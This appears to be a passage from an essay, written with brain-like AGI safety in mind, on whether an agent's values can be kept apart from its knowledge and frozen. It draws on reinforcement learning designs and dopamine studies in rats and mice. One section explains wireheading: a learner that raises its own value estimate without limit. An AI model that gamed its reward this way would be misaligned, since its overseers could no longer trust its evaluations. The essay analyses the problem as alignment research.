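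This agent meets all four conditions from the last section, provided φ stays fixed. Its predictions and preferences have separate parameters and separate errors. We can state how much the rat wants food without saying where it expects to find any, and we can change or freeze w while ψ keeps learning.

The same split works for people's tastes. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) predicts which of several responses a person would prefer. A large set of shared parameters turns each response into features, and each person has a much smaller set of their own. We can read each feature as a criterion people use to judge responses. But this model learns both sets of parameters from people's preference rankings.

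### What successor features need

The derivation works only if the features φ stay fixed, and designers usually choose them in advance. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as one of the method's main limitations, because the chosen features may miss important aspects of the environment. If one of them is "smile" and it later splits into two features, the same three scenes cause the same problem, this time in the reward weights.

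Letting the agent learn φ along with everything else can also cause representation collapse, in which φ has the same value in every state. Then ψ = φ/(1 − γ) is a perfect prediction and the learning error is zero, but the features no longer distinguish food from water. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) avoids this by starting from given features, and leaves learning them jointly to future work.

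*Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (2024) learns the features φ and the successor features ψ together, training both on the error in the final values, ψ·w. The method treats φ as fixed while it learns w from reward, because learning φ and w at once can be unstable. This approach prevents collapse, but the error that shapes the features depends on w, so preferences affect which features the agent learns.

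The other limit is that ψ depends on the rat's policy, and a sensible policy depends on w. Barreto and colleagues define ψ for a particular policy because what happens after the rat turns left depends on what it does next. Suppose there is a trough beside the food that holds five times as much water as the spout on the right. The hungry rat ignores the trough, so its ψ for left is still (0.9, 0), which is accurate only if it keeps behaving as it does when hungry. When it becomes thirsty, still using that ψ, it values left at 0.9 and right at 9, so it goes right, although it could have had 5 × 0.9 × 10 = 45 by going left and drinking from the trough.

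Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing successor features for several policies. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of them. A rat that had learned one policy for hunger and another for thirst would find the trough. Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as every stored one, minus at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in the stored values. With γ at 0.9 and values accurate to within 0.1, the loss is at most 2. The guarantee is relative to the stored policies, which might all be bad for the agent's new preferences. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert, Tellex and Littman, 2017) also reports significant benefits from implementing the approach, but some fundamental limitations.

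When w is frozen, ψ's dependence on the policy matters less than the need for fixed features φ. The agent can keep correcting ψ as its behaviour changes, and outdated predictions are a concern only if someone edits w. But a brain-like learner can't keep φ fixed throughout its life.

### One network or two

Most current agents don't use successor features. Many have an actor, a network that picks actions directly, and a critic that helps train it. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), designers commonly use a single network for both, with separate outputs for the value and the action. The errors from both outputs then change the shared features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that sharing saves computation but causes interference, because the actor and the critic may need different features. If the critic's error dominates, for example, the features may become good for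 predicting value but poor for choosing better actions.

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared shared and separate networks for the actor and critic on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. For PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, they measured how the information in the features changed when the actor and critic each had their own network.

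| Information in the features | Actor, compared with a shared network | Critic, compared with a shared network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| How valuable the current state is | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments followed one another | −96% | +324% |

The separate networks performed better than a shared one, even one with four times as many parameters. But the last row suggests that splitting the network doesn't separate values from knowledge. The critic's features became far more informative about which moments follow which, and that is knowledge about how the world works. A critic has to predict future reward, so it learns such facts itself if it doesn't get them from a world model, and freezing this critic would freeze those facts too.

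In the second row, the actor's features surprisingly held more information about value, even though the critic's errors could no longer reach them. Garcin and colleagues examined whether the actor had become better at extracting this information or the critic had steered it towards situations that contained more of it. The actor extracted almost the same share of the available information as before, but more was available, which favours the second explanation. Values can therefore shape knowledge without any shared weights, even when the critic's weights are frozen, because they influence where an agent goes and so what it learns about.

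### Critics on top of a world model

In some artificial agents, the critic reads the internal state of a learned world model, much as the rat's critic does. These agents show how much value learning has to change the features that the critic reads.

The Dreamer series, from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, is the best-documented case. Its agents learn a world model from recorded experience and then practise in futures that the model predicts. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes the second version, in which the world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn, so their errors never change its features. Errors in predicting reward and in reconstructing the game's images did change the features, and an experiment blocked each in turn. Each game's score was measured as a fraction of the human world record and capped at 1. Averaged over 55 Atari games, the full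 agent scored 0.25, compared with 0.24 when reward errors couldn't change the features and 0.01 when image errors couldn't.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, ran a similar test of the third version on 14 tasks, this time blocking value errors as well as reward errors. The agent again relied mainly on reconstructing its inputs. Earlier algorithms often relied on reward and value errors alone. MuZero, for example, learns its model of each game through that game's value errors.

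More recent results are similar. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks. They then continued its training both with and without letting reward errors change the part that predicts what happens next. They scored the predicted videos by how much they improved on repeating the last frame. The improvement was 3.14 decibels with reward errors and 3.01 without, which they did not consider a significant difference. Rewards therefore had little effect on the quality of the predictions, but the features may still have changed, since recoding them would leave the predictions equally good.

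Designers now make different choices about which errors may change the features that a critic reads:

| Agent | What the critic reads | What trains those features |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | World model's state | Images and rewards |
| Dreamer 4 | Output of the world model's main network | Video, then also actions and rewards |
| TD-MPC2 | Learned description of the state | Dynamics, rewards and values |
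| MR.Q | Learned description of the state and action | Dynamics and rewards |
| MPAIL2 | Learned description of the state | Prediction of the next description |

MR.Q, from *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is the closest of these to V = w·φ, because its features were designed so that the true value would be approximately a weighted sum of them. According to *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), TD-MPC2 trains its features on every error at once.

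*Online World Modeling* describes MPAIL2, a robot learner that has to infer its reward from demonstrations. When its designers followed TD-MPC2 and let reward and value errors shape the features, the features could collapse. The inferred reward then didn't distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, so the robot had nothing to learn from. Training the features without those errors avoided this failure. TD-MPC2's approach may be safer when the reward is given instead of inferred.

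Other designers routinely keep value errors from reaching the world model. In *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026), a small network uses 3,072 features of a large video model to estimate a robot's chance of success, giving more weight to early success. The network's errors don't reach the video model. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), task rewards can't change the world model while the agent explores out of curiosity, but they can when the agent later adapts to a task from a few examples.

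Knowledge and values can thus be trained separately, often with little downside. But blocking the critic's errors only protects the world model from the critic, and freezing values requires protecting the critic from changes in the world model. The critic still reads the world model's features, so its values change when the features do. This is harmless in an ordinary agent such as DreamerV3, which trains its world model and critic concurrently, because the readout can adjust to the new features. It is a problem for a frozen readout, which can't adjust.

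Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), almost reverses the proposal to freeze values. It first learns to predict video, then learns to predict actions and rewards for given tasks. The main network then stays frozen while the actor and critic learn in imagination. Information flows from the rest of the network to the part that processes the task, but not back, so the world model's predictions can depend on the agent's actions but not directly on its current task. Having learned only from recordings, the agent obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes of the video game Minecraft. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds without practising in the game.

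The world model's features stay fixed because its knowledge does. Hafner and colleagues found that letting the whole network keep learning at this stage brought small extra benefits, but they then had to keep training it to predict video and rewards and to imitate its earlier behaviour, or it would lose those abilities. Retraining a shared network after every new fact to hold its values steady, as in the last section, would be similar. For the smile, that would again mean deciding whether the 2 for scene B was worth preserving.

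The engineer could instead give the critic its own frozen copy of the old features, as in the reward-shaping experiment. The critic would always compute w·φ_old(s), while the world model kept learning in a separate network. To score an imagined future, the agent would have to convert its new predictions into a form the old network could take as input, such as images, which Dreamer's world models can already produce. The value of any given image would then never change. But the critic would not benefit from anything the world model later learned about people's faces, so it would always give a posed smile and a happy one the same value of 2.

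## Thought assessors and the signals that train them

In Byrnes's model of the brain, hundreds or perhaps thousands of thought assessors take input from the same world model. One predicts valence, and each of the others predicts one innate reaction, such as crying, freezing, getting goosebumps or releasing the stress hormone cortisol. Byrnes presents the model as his own hypothesis, and he has corrected its anatomy several times since first publishing it in 2022.

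### From a thought to a verdict

The model divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts life with no useful content and acquires it from experience. The steering subsystem consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits are mostly innate. Byrnes (2026) argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from the steering subsystem.

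Suppose someone sitting downstairs feels cold and thinks of going upstairs for a sweater. The cortex produces this thought, within limits set by the senses and the world model. For example, a person looking at an empty desk can imagine a cat on it, but can't think that they are seeing one. The assessors take the thought's active features as input, and each makes a forecast. One predicts warmth soon, others predict no pain and no tears, and another predicts that the thought is good overall. Byrnes calls the set of forecasts a scorecard. The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger and so on, and sets the thought's actual valence. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and moves the person's legs. If it is negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.

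The steering subsystem also sends each assessor a correction, which is the number its forecast should have been. The assessor adjusts its synapses so that similar thoughts produce better forecasts.

Every cortex develops its own code for sweaters, so evolution could not have wired the sweater neurons to anything in advance. The scorecard solves this problem because evolution could build an output that always means "release cortisol" and an assessor that learns which cortical patterns should trigger it.

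By default, whatever thought is active when the correction arrives gets the credit or the blame, which can lead to errors. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett once felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and took them for love, when she was coming down with flu. Byrnes suspects that the brain reduces such errors by limiting the inputs to each assessor. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes vomiting, but not to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. This would make sense if the nausea assessor received information about tastes but not about sounds.

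### When a forecast causes what it forecasts

An assessor that predicted only a fraction of a second ahead would not help much with climbing the stairs. In Byrnes's model, "defer-to-predictor mode" lets it predict further ahead. In this mode, the steering subsystem produces the reaction that the assessor predicts and sends that prediction back to the assessor as the correct answer.

He uses digestion as an example. An assessor predicts that the animal will need digestive enzymes, and the steering subsystem makes the body produce them. As long as the animal's situation and thoughts stay the same, the assessor's output matches the correction signal it receives, so the error is zero and no synapses change.

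Errors arise in "override mode", when the steering subsystem replaces the forecast with its own value. If the animal is eating and has too few enzymes, an innate circuit raises production. If production has continued for a long time without food, the circuit stops it. With enough experience, the upward and downward overrides balance out, and the assessor triggers enzyme production at about the right times.

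For valence, the same loop gives a relative of temporal-difference learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[z − V(s)]

Here z is the override value if there is an override. Otherwise, it is V(s′), the assessor's next forecast. The textbook rule uses r + γV(s′) instead of z. While the person climbs the stairs to get a sweater, there is no override, so only the forecast keeps them climbing. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits for warmth and touch override the forecast with a high value. The idea "I'm getting my sweater" has been active the whole time, so it can gain value in a single step.

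A textbook critic estimates the sum of future rewards, whereas Byrnes's critic predicts the next override. Suppose a stubbed toe brings a reward of −1 every second. Without discounting, the textbook critic learns a value of −20 for a toe that hurts for 20 seconds and −40 for one that hurts for 40. Byrnes's version learns a value of about −1 for both. He prefers it because he doesn't think of the longer pain as twice as bad, and five minutes later he wouldn't remember which was which. He expects the brain's real rule to match neither version exactly.

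Byrnes also uses the loop to explain how David Burns, who writes about exposure therapy, lost his fear of heights. As a schoolboy, Burns climbed a 12-foot ladder and stood at the top in terror until, after about 15 minutes, the fear suddenly vanished. Afterwards he loved working on ladders. Byrnes speculates that the fear assessors kept predicting fear until a brainstem circuit overrode them because nothing was happening, and the resulting error retrained them. If the assessors had been frozen, the override would still have calmed Burns on the ladder, but he would have been just as frightened the next day because they would not have been retrained.

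Overrides can change what an animal wants even without any learning. Very salty water is normally unpleasant, so the valence assessor forecasts something bad. But if the animal is short of salt, the steering subsystem can combine the forecast "salt soon" with the body's need for salt and issue a high valence. Freezing every assessor would therefore not keep the animal's wants constant, because the steering subsystem would still respond differently to the same scorecard as the body's needs changed.

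### Which kinds of separation the model claims

Byrnes's model stores knowledge and values in different synapses. Knowledge is mostly in the cortex, and the assessors are mostly in the striatum and related areas, such as the lateral septum and part of the amygdala. Byrnes thinks different regions of the cortex learn from different errors and that some behave rather like assessors, so the border is not sharp. The Asterisk essay describes a similar idea its author proposed in 2016, that evolution built many specific cost functions, each of which might train a different part of the cortex.

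Values and knowledge are also trained separately, though not completely. The assessors learn only from the steering subsystem's corrections. The cortex learns mainly by predicting sensory input, but it also learns from valence which thoughts to produce. Byrnes illustrates the separation with cocaine, pointing out that people become addicted by using it, not by reading about it. He has never taken it, but he has read papers on how it acts in the brain and is confident that it would give him intense feelings. Yet the thought of taking it leaves him more or less unmoved, because his world model has learned about these effects and his assessors haven't.

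The model does not separate the content of values from the content of knowledge. Byrnes says that a person can like football only because "football" is a concept in their world model. The assessor that forecasts crying might take input from cortical neurons that represent kittens shivering in cold rain. The same neurons help the person recognise wet kittens and predict what will happen to them. Like the linear critic's weights, a strong synapse from those neurons to the assessor has no meaning by itself.

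This is also how a fact can change a feeling. When someone learns that a trusted friend has been lying for years, the thought of the friend gains new features, such as betrayal, that the assessors already respond to. The thought's valence falls at once, although no assessor has changed. The assessors can then learn to associate the friend's face and name with the bad feeling. Freezing the assessors would block only this later learning.

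Byrnes also doubts that the brain marks its desires as final (wanted for their own sake) or instrumental (wanted as a means to something else). When he first had a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket because he wanted to check Twitter. After a while he reached for it without knowing why, because the movement had acquired a positive valence of its own. He thinks the computation looks the same whether a thought is good as a means or as an end. If so, freezing would preserve both kinds of desire, including many that made sense only under old circumstances. He speculates that designers of an artificial learner could label each valued concept with the innate drive its value came from.

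As with the linear critic, changing values without changing knowledge is easier than the reverse. In an artificial learner, the steering subsystem might compute valence as a weighted average of several forecasts, such as one for curiosity and one for altruism. Engineers could immediately change what the agent wants by changing those weights.

### Would a single learner set its own value to the maximum?

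Byrnes argues that the brain must train its evaluations separately. He reasons that brains had to evolve ways to estimate how well a course of action serves an animal's genetic fitness and to find courses of action that score well on that estimate. Learning helps with both tasks, but the learner that searches for actions adjusts itself to get higher scores. If it could adjust the estimator's parameters by the same rule, it would set the estimate to infinity. This is a form of wireheading, a term that comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains until they collapsed.

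Suppose a linear critic has one feature, φ = 1, with weight w = 4, so it values a plan at 4, but following the plan brings a reward of 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, a learner that changes w to maximize wφ will move w to 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and so on forever, whatever the reward. A learner that changes w to make wφ match the reward instead adds 0.1 × (3 − 4) to w, which lowers it to 3.9 and, after repeated updates, brings it close to 3.

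Byrnes is right that a critic can't learn by maximising its own output. How much we can conclude from this about values and knowledge depends on his premises.

He assumes that the brain has a learned evaluator, or critic. Some learning algorithms do without one. REINFORCE, for example, makes actions more likely when reward follows them. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) fitted REINFORCE, actor-critic and value-based models to the choices of mice, and all fitted about equally well. The task was not designed to tell these models apart, but the result shows that an animal's choices may reveal little about whether it has a critic. The case for a critic has to come from the brain or from engineering, where critics have proved useful.

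A single end-to-end learner doesn't have to apply the maximising rule to all its parameters, although the argument also assumes that it would. The third toy agent, the single network that scores actions directly, adjusts every weight to reduce its reward prediction error, so its scores don't grow without limit. Agents whose actor and critic share a network also avoid the problem, because the actor's update treats the critic's estimate as a fixed number. The argument therefore supports separate update rules but not separate storage.

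More importantly for freezing, the argument separates finding plans from evaluating them, rather than knowing from valuing. A learner that predicted both the next sight and the next reward by reducing its errors would have no incentive to inflate either prediction. *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network* (2025) describes a model that comes close to this. A single reward prediction error trains both a network of units that feed back on one another, which describes the situation, and the readout that turns this description into a value. The error reaches the network through random connections, because real neurons have no way to use the downstream weights that the standard method requires. The model learned both parts, but its features only had to be good for predicting reward, so it doesn't test a world model that must also predict sights and sounds.

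Byrnes adds that we need some explanation of why people don't all wirehead within five minutes of birth, though he grants that they do it a little, since most people want to feel good. Separate update rules are one explanation, and overrides are another. An assessor that forecast an enormous value would have no error in defer-to-predictor mode, but it would have a large error as soon as the steering subsystem overrode the forecast with a realistic value.

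Separate rules don't remove the problem completely, either. The cortex searches for thoughts with high valence, and it can change the assessors' inputs even though it can't change the assessors. Byrnes, for example, can bring on tears, at least a little, by imagining the kittens. In the linear critic, w·φ can rise through changes in φ as well as in w. Freezing w makes this worse in one respect, because a frozen critic can't be corrected when a thought it scored far too high leads to a worse outcome than predicted.

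### Rats, neutral sounds and dopamine

Neuroscientists have long interpreted the activity of dopamine neurons as a reward prediction error, and in Byrnes's model dopamine carries corrections to most of the assessors. If values and knowledge are trained separately, and dopamine trains only values, then dopamine neurons should not respond to errors in predictions about things that have no value.

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, tested this with sensory preconditioning, in which animals learn that one neutral cue follows another before either is paired with food. They used four ten-second sounds (a tone, a siren, a clicker and white noise) as cues A, B, C and D, and varied the assignment from rat to rat.

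| Phase | Sessions | What the rats experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditioning | 2 | A followed by B, and C followed by D, six times each per session, without food |
| Conditioning | 6 | B followed by two sugar pellets, and D by nothing, six times each per session |
| Probe | 1 | Three reminders each of B with food and D without, then A and C six times each without food |

A never came before food, so a rat that goes to the food port when it hears A must be combining two things it learned separately, that A leads to B and that B leads to food.

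The main experiment began with 24 male rats. Three lost their head implants, and Costa and colleagues excluded seven more that did not respond at least twice as much to B as to D, which left 14. A fluorescent sensor measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core and the dorsomedial striatum, both parts of the striatum.

At the start of preconditioning, all four sounds produced similar peaks of dopamine in the accumbens. The peaks shrank with repetition, as they would if dopamine tracked only novelty, but those for B and D, which the preceding sound predicted, shrank faster and further than those for A and C. The same pattern developed more slowly in the dorsomedial striatum. The rats showed no sign of expecting food, and spent equally little time in the food port during each sound.

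To test whether prediction was responsible, Costa and colleagues trained five more rats in the same way and reversed the order of each pair halfway through a third session. The response to B and D returned immediately now that nothing predicted them, and the response to A and C began to fall. Familiarity can't explain this, because the rats had heard all four sounds equally often.

Another six rats heard the second sounds swapped, so that D followed A and B followed C. A sound still came second, but dopamine rose because it was the wrong one. This response built up more slowly, over as much as three seconds, perhaps because the rats needed time to tell the new sound from the one they expected. Two more rats received a mutated sensor that doesn't react to dopamine. Their recordings showed no peaks, so the peaks in the other rats were not an artefact of the equipment.

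During conditioning, the same two sites showed the familiar reward prediction error, more strongly in the accumbens. The response to the pellets shrank and the response to B grew.

The value-only view could still hold if sounds are valuable in themselves, for instance because they might carry information. Costa and colleagues reply that A should then have gained value by predicting B, and that the dopamine response to A should have grown, as the response to B did once B predicted food, but it shrank. They also cite earlier evidence that sounds trained this way don't work as rewards. It would be harder to rule out a value that faded as the sounds became familiar, though this would not easily explain why swapping two familiar sounds brought the response back.

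These recordings show only that dopamine accompanies errors about neutral cues. Costa and colleagues cite earlier experiments as evidence that dopamine helps animals learn from these errors. In those experiments, which used a similar task, switching dopamine neurons on or off with light changed what rats learned about neutral cues.

### What silencing the orbitofrontal cortex removed

The main experiment used 14 rats. In eight of them, cells in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, carried an artificial receptor that silences the cells when a certain drug is present. In the other six, the cells carried only a fluorescent marker. All 14 rats received the drug before the probe, so its side effects can't explain a difference between the groups.

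Both groups still went to the food port more for B than for D, so silencing the orbitofrontal cortex had spared the directly trained value. The six control rats also responded more to A than to C (p = 0.031), which shows that they had inferred a value for A. The eight rats with a silenced orbitofrontal cortex did not (p = 0.313), so silencing had removed the inferred value.

The dopamine results from the probe are less clear. Silencing reduced the accumbens response to A (p = 0.043) and had no significant effect on the response to any other sound. But the control rats, which treated A and C differently, had similar dopamine responses to both (p = 0.326). This surprised Costa and colleagues, because an earlier study found that dopamine neurons fire more for A than for C. They suggest that dopamine release may not always follow the firing of the neurons, or that their method may have missed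 a small difference. Because there were so few animals, the dopamine results deserve less weight than the preconditioning result, which appeared in three separate groups.

The behaviour still matters for freezing, because the control rats wanted to respond to A although no reward had ever followed it. Suppose we froze a rat's critic after it learned that B means food, and the rat then learned that A leads to B. If the rat could still infer that A leads to food, it would start to respond to A, and this new want would come entirely from new knowledge.

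### Prediction errors for separate features

Other findings had already cast doubt on the idea that dopamine sends the same signal to the whole striatum. Ben Engelhard recorded dopamine neurons in mice during a complex decision task and took the confusing results to Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, Daw first advised him to fit them to the standard reward prediction error. But different neurons responded to different features of the task, though their responses were more alike when the reward arrived.

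Daw, Engelhard and their colleagues eventually proposed a feature-specific model, in which each dopamine neuron computes a reward prediction error from only some of the features. We can write a simple version by splitting the linear critic's error among N neurons, one for each feature:

δᵢ = r/N + γwᵢφᵢ(s′) − wᵢφᵢ(s)

The δᵢ sum to the ordinary reward prediction error. Suppose γ is 0.9 and there are two neurons, one for "grain ahead" with a weight of 4 and one for "door open" with a weight of 2. When grain comes into view and the door is shut, only the first neuron responds, with an error of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. When the rat eats the grain, and both features are then absent, both neurons respond. The reward of 10 is split equally between them, so their errors are 5 − 4 = 1 and 5 − 0 = 5.

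*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports a visual dopamine signal in the dorsomedial striatum. This fits the model because that area receives input from the visual cortex, but the signal could also come from the superior colliculus, another visual area.

In this model, the brain can correct the value of one feature without changing the others. But as Costa and colleagues point out, all the model's errors are still errors in predicting reward. During preconditioning there is no reward, and none of the sounds has acquired a weight, so every δᵢ is zero, and the dopamine that followed an unexpected B must have come from something other than these errors.

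Experiments with individual rewards provide similar evidence. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recorded dopamine neurons in rats while changing either the number of drops in a reward or its flavour. The neurons fired more for extra drops, an error in predicting value, and for a new flavour, an error in predicting what the reward is. Some dopamine signals may reflect errors in predicting the animal's own actions, which is relevant to habits.

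### Values made by stimulation

None of this casts doubt on dopamine's role in training values. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues showed that activating dopamine neurons is enough to create value signals in the striatum, even when an animal earns no other reward. Their mice turned a wheel left or right. One direction led to a sound 70% of the time, and the other led to it 10% of the time. The sound meant the mouse could lick a spout to receive one second of dopamine stimulation. The better direction changed without warning, and the mice kept adjusting their choices.

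Pan-Vazquez and colleagues recorded 5,109 neurons in the striatum of eight mice, and the activity of about 20% of them tracked the value of turning left or right. The stimulated dopamine neurons project mainly to the nucleus accumbens, but surprisingly, only 13.6% of neurons there tracked the value of an action, compared with 27.3% in the middle part of the caudoputamen, a larger region of the striatum. The mice also turned out to be working for the sound, not the stimulation itself. The researchers conclude that dopamine first makes the sound valuable, and the sound then supports learning about actions.

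This fits Byrnes's claim that a signal from outside the learning subsystem can install values in it. But the mouse first came to value a sound, which its brain had to recognise before it could assign value to it. The experiment also located neurons whose activity varies with value, but the synapses that store the value may be elsewhere.

A longer experiment suggests that training on reward changes features as well. Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, trained 40 mice to turn a wheel according to which side of a screen showed a pattern. Thirty learned the task, typically after about 19 days. Some used the patterns on both sides. Others used the pattern on only one side and turned the wheel the other way whenever it was missing, which worked just as well. In these mice, dopamine in the dorsolateral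 striatum responded to the pattern they used but hardly at all to the other, although they were equally accurate on both.

Standard models with a fixed list of features could not reproduce this, but a deep network could if several teaching signals each updated some of its connections. Liebana and colleagues infer that the mice were refining their descriptions of the task throughout training. If the brain learns as the network does, reward errors change the features as well as the readout, so the second toy agent's condition for separate training fails.

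### One messenger, different targets

Byrnes can reply that dopamine can carry one signal to one group of synapses and a different signal to another. His model already relies on this, because when something frightening happens, the assessor for freezing in terror should receive a positive error while the valence assessor receives a negative one. He cites recordings of dopamine neurons that fire in bursts at unpleasant events. Most of these neurons project to areas where he expects to find assessors like the one for freezing.

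There is good support for the general idea. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* reports that fruit flies and mammals both have subtypes of dopamine neuron that respond to different things, such as rewards, threats, novelty or movement, and that many of these subtypes can be identified by where they project. Liebana and colleagues found that early in training, rewards released dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum but almost none in the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum.

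*Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* (2023) used a simulated network to show that even broad, unspecific dopamine connections can in principle deliver a usable list of separate errors to the striatum. Whether the striatum uses dopamine this way remains to be tested.

*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related scheme with a separate value function for each type of reward. In one simulation, an agent wandered around a grid of 36 squares containing three objects and learned a separate set of values for each object. Such an agent can switch from one object to another when its needs change, like the rat with successor features. Byrnes's steering subsystem can similarly respond differently to the same scorecard. In both Byrnes's model and *Reward Bases*, several reward-related errors train several predictors at once. Beren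 Millidge also has a rival account of where human values come from.

Costa and colleagues found both kinds of error in the same places, which is a problem for the reply. An optical fibre collects light from many nerve endings, so errors about sounds and errors about food could still have reached different synapses within the area it covers. Nobody has shown that they did, and recordings by Takahashi and colleagues suggest that dopamine neurons can signal both.

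Byrnes could also say that the errors about sounds were errors in forecasting an innate reaction, not errors about knowledge. A sudden noise makes a rat turn its head, and an assessor could learn to forecast that. The dopamine response to B would then shrink because A had made the head-turn predictable. This would explain most of preconditioning, but the swapped pairs are harder to explain this way. D startles a rat about as much as B does, so an assessor that forecast only the startle should have made little error when D came after A. To account for the swapped pairs, it would need to forecast a slightly different reaction to each sound, and it would then be learning which sound comes next.

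Even if each synapse receives only one kind of error, an engineer could not freeze a brain's values alone by shutting off dopamine. Costa and colleagues cite earlier work in which drugs that blocked dopamine receptors throughout the brain disrupted preconditioning, so the animals also failed to learn which neutral cues followed others.

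## Accounts that place values inside the world model

Byrnes places values in thought assessors, which are separate from the world model. Other researchers expect no separate store of values, or only a minor one. If they are right, freezing the critic of a brain-like learner could leave most of its values free to change.

### Values as concepts learned by prediction

Beren Millidge, who co-wrote *Reward Bases*, proposed in 2023 that human values are mainly linguistic concepts in the cortex, meaning abstract ideas that people can put into words, such as justice or loyalty. In his view, people learn these values by prediction, much as they learn what a chair is, and innate reward signals, such as those for food and pain, only weakly influence them. Millidge calls the proposal speculative.

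Children hear adults praise and blame each other. To predict what those adults will say and do next, a child's world model needs a concept of fairness, even if fairness has never brought the child any reward. At this stage the concept is only knowledge, just as an anthropologist can learn to predict what a village will condemn without sharing the village's values.

Millidge describes two ways in which such a concept comes to guide action. One is through a learned reward model, which works much like a critic. The reward model takes the world model's features as input, and because adults praise fair behaviour, it learns to score fairness highly. It also gives similar scores to concepts that the world model represents in similar ways, so value can spread by association.

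Suppose the world model describes each concept with two features, and the reward model gives them weights of 2 and 0. "Freedom" has the features (1, 0) and a value of 2, while a certain tax policy has (0, 1) and a value of 0. If a politician mentions the two together for years, each begins to help predict the other, so the world model's descriptions of them become more alike. Say the policy moves to (0.6, 0.8). Its value rises to 1.2, although supporting it has brought no reward and the weights have not changed. Millidge thinks most propaganda works like this. He also uses this to explain why people's opinions on logically unrelated political issues tend to correlate.

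The other way bypasses reward. People who are fed, warm and safe get little guidance from their basic drives, and Millidge thinks they then ask themselves what they should do. They can answer using their world model, which has learned to predict which actions people call right, and the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, uses the answer to guide what they do. Signals from the cortex also reach the dopamine neurons, so a thought such as "that was fair" can act as a reward and train later habits of thinking.

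Freezing the reward model would prevent only some of this. The agent could still reason about what it should do, and its conclusions would change whenever the people around it began to use the word "should" differently.

### Whether people absorb their culture by prediction

Millidge's main evidence, given in a comment on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, is moral change. Before the 18th century, he argues, almost nobody objected to slavery, although many people saw slaves suffer every day. Few people today object to eating meat, despite what it does to animals. Hardly anyone before the 18th century had utilitarian intuitions, which give everyone's wellbeing equal weight, but some people now feel them viscerally. In his explanation, people used explicit reasoning to extend their sympathies, culture passed on the results, and later generations trained their own value functions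 to match.

Innate drives can't have changed much in three centuries, so whatever changed must be something that people learn. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that innate drives settle our moral opinions, but not against Byrnes, whose thought assessors also learn. He and Millidge disagree about which kind of learning is responsible for the change.

Byrnes replied that Millidge's description fits language models but not people. A language model absorbs culture by prediction because its predictions are also its behaviour. If it learns to predict what a kind person would write, it writes kind things. A person can predict what a rude uncle will say at dinner without saying it too. Byrnes thinks people take on their culture's values because innate drives make them want to, which makes this a case of reinforcement learning. As evidence, he points out that people copy selectively,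 favouring the habits and preferences of those they regard as high-status.

He also thinks Millidge exaggerates how unnatural utilitarian compassion is. In his view, every movement draws on some innate force, such as compassion, spite, curiosity or righteous indignation. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, draws mostly on compassion, while xenophobia draws on a different force. If prediction alone could install a value, enough repetition should be able to make people care whether trees have an even or an odd number of leaves, but no comparable movement campaigns about this.

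This challenge is fair against the route that bypasses reward, but weaker against Millidge's full account, in which a new concept gains value by association with concepts that already have value. Millidge also accepts that people give more weight to sources they feel close to. Byrnes accepts that a value acquired through social drives can become a desire in its own right. He thinks his own wish to act with integrity began that way, and he feels it even when he is sure nobody would find out.

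In the same discussion, Byrnes cites studies finding that identical twins have about equally similar personalities whether they grow up together or in different families in the same country. This is evidence against parents being the main source of a child's values. It is much weaker evidence against the influence of culture, which the separated twins still share. Byrnes agrees that a twin of Nelson Mandela who grew up among the Yanomami of the Amazon would probably have had quite different goals.

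A better test would separate a child's exposure to a speaker from her admiration for that speaker. Suppose a girl spends a hundred hours with a neighbour she dislikes and ten with a cousin she looks up to, and the two disagree about whether it is wrong to kill insects. She will probably be better at predicting the neighbour. If she still adopts the cousin's view, exposure and prediction can't explain it, and something must have made her want to be like her cousin.

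### One learned structure or two

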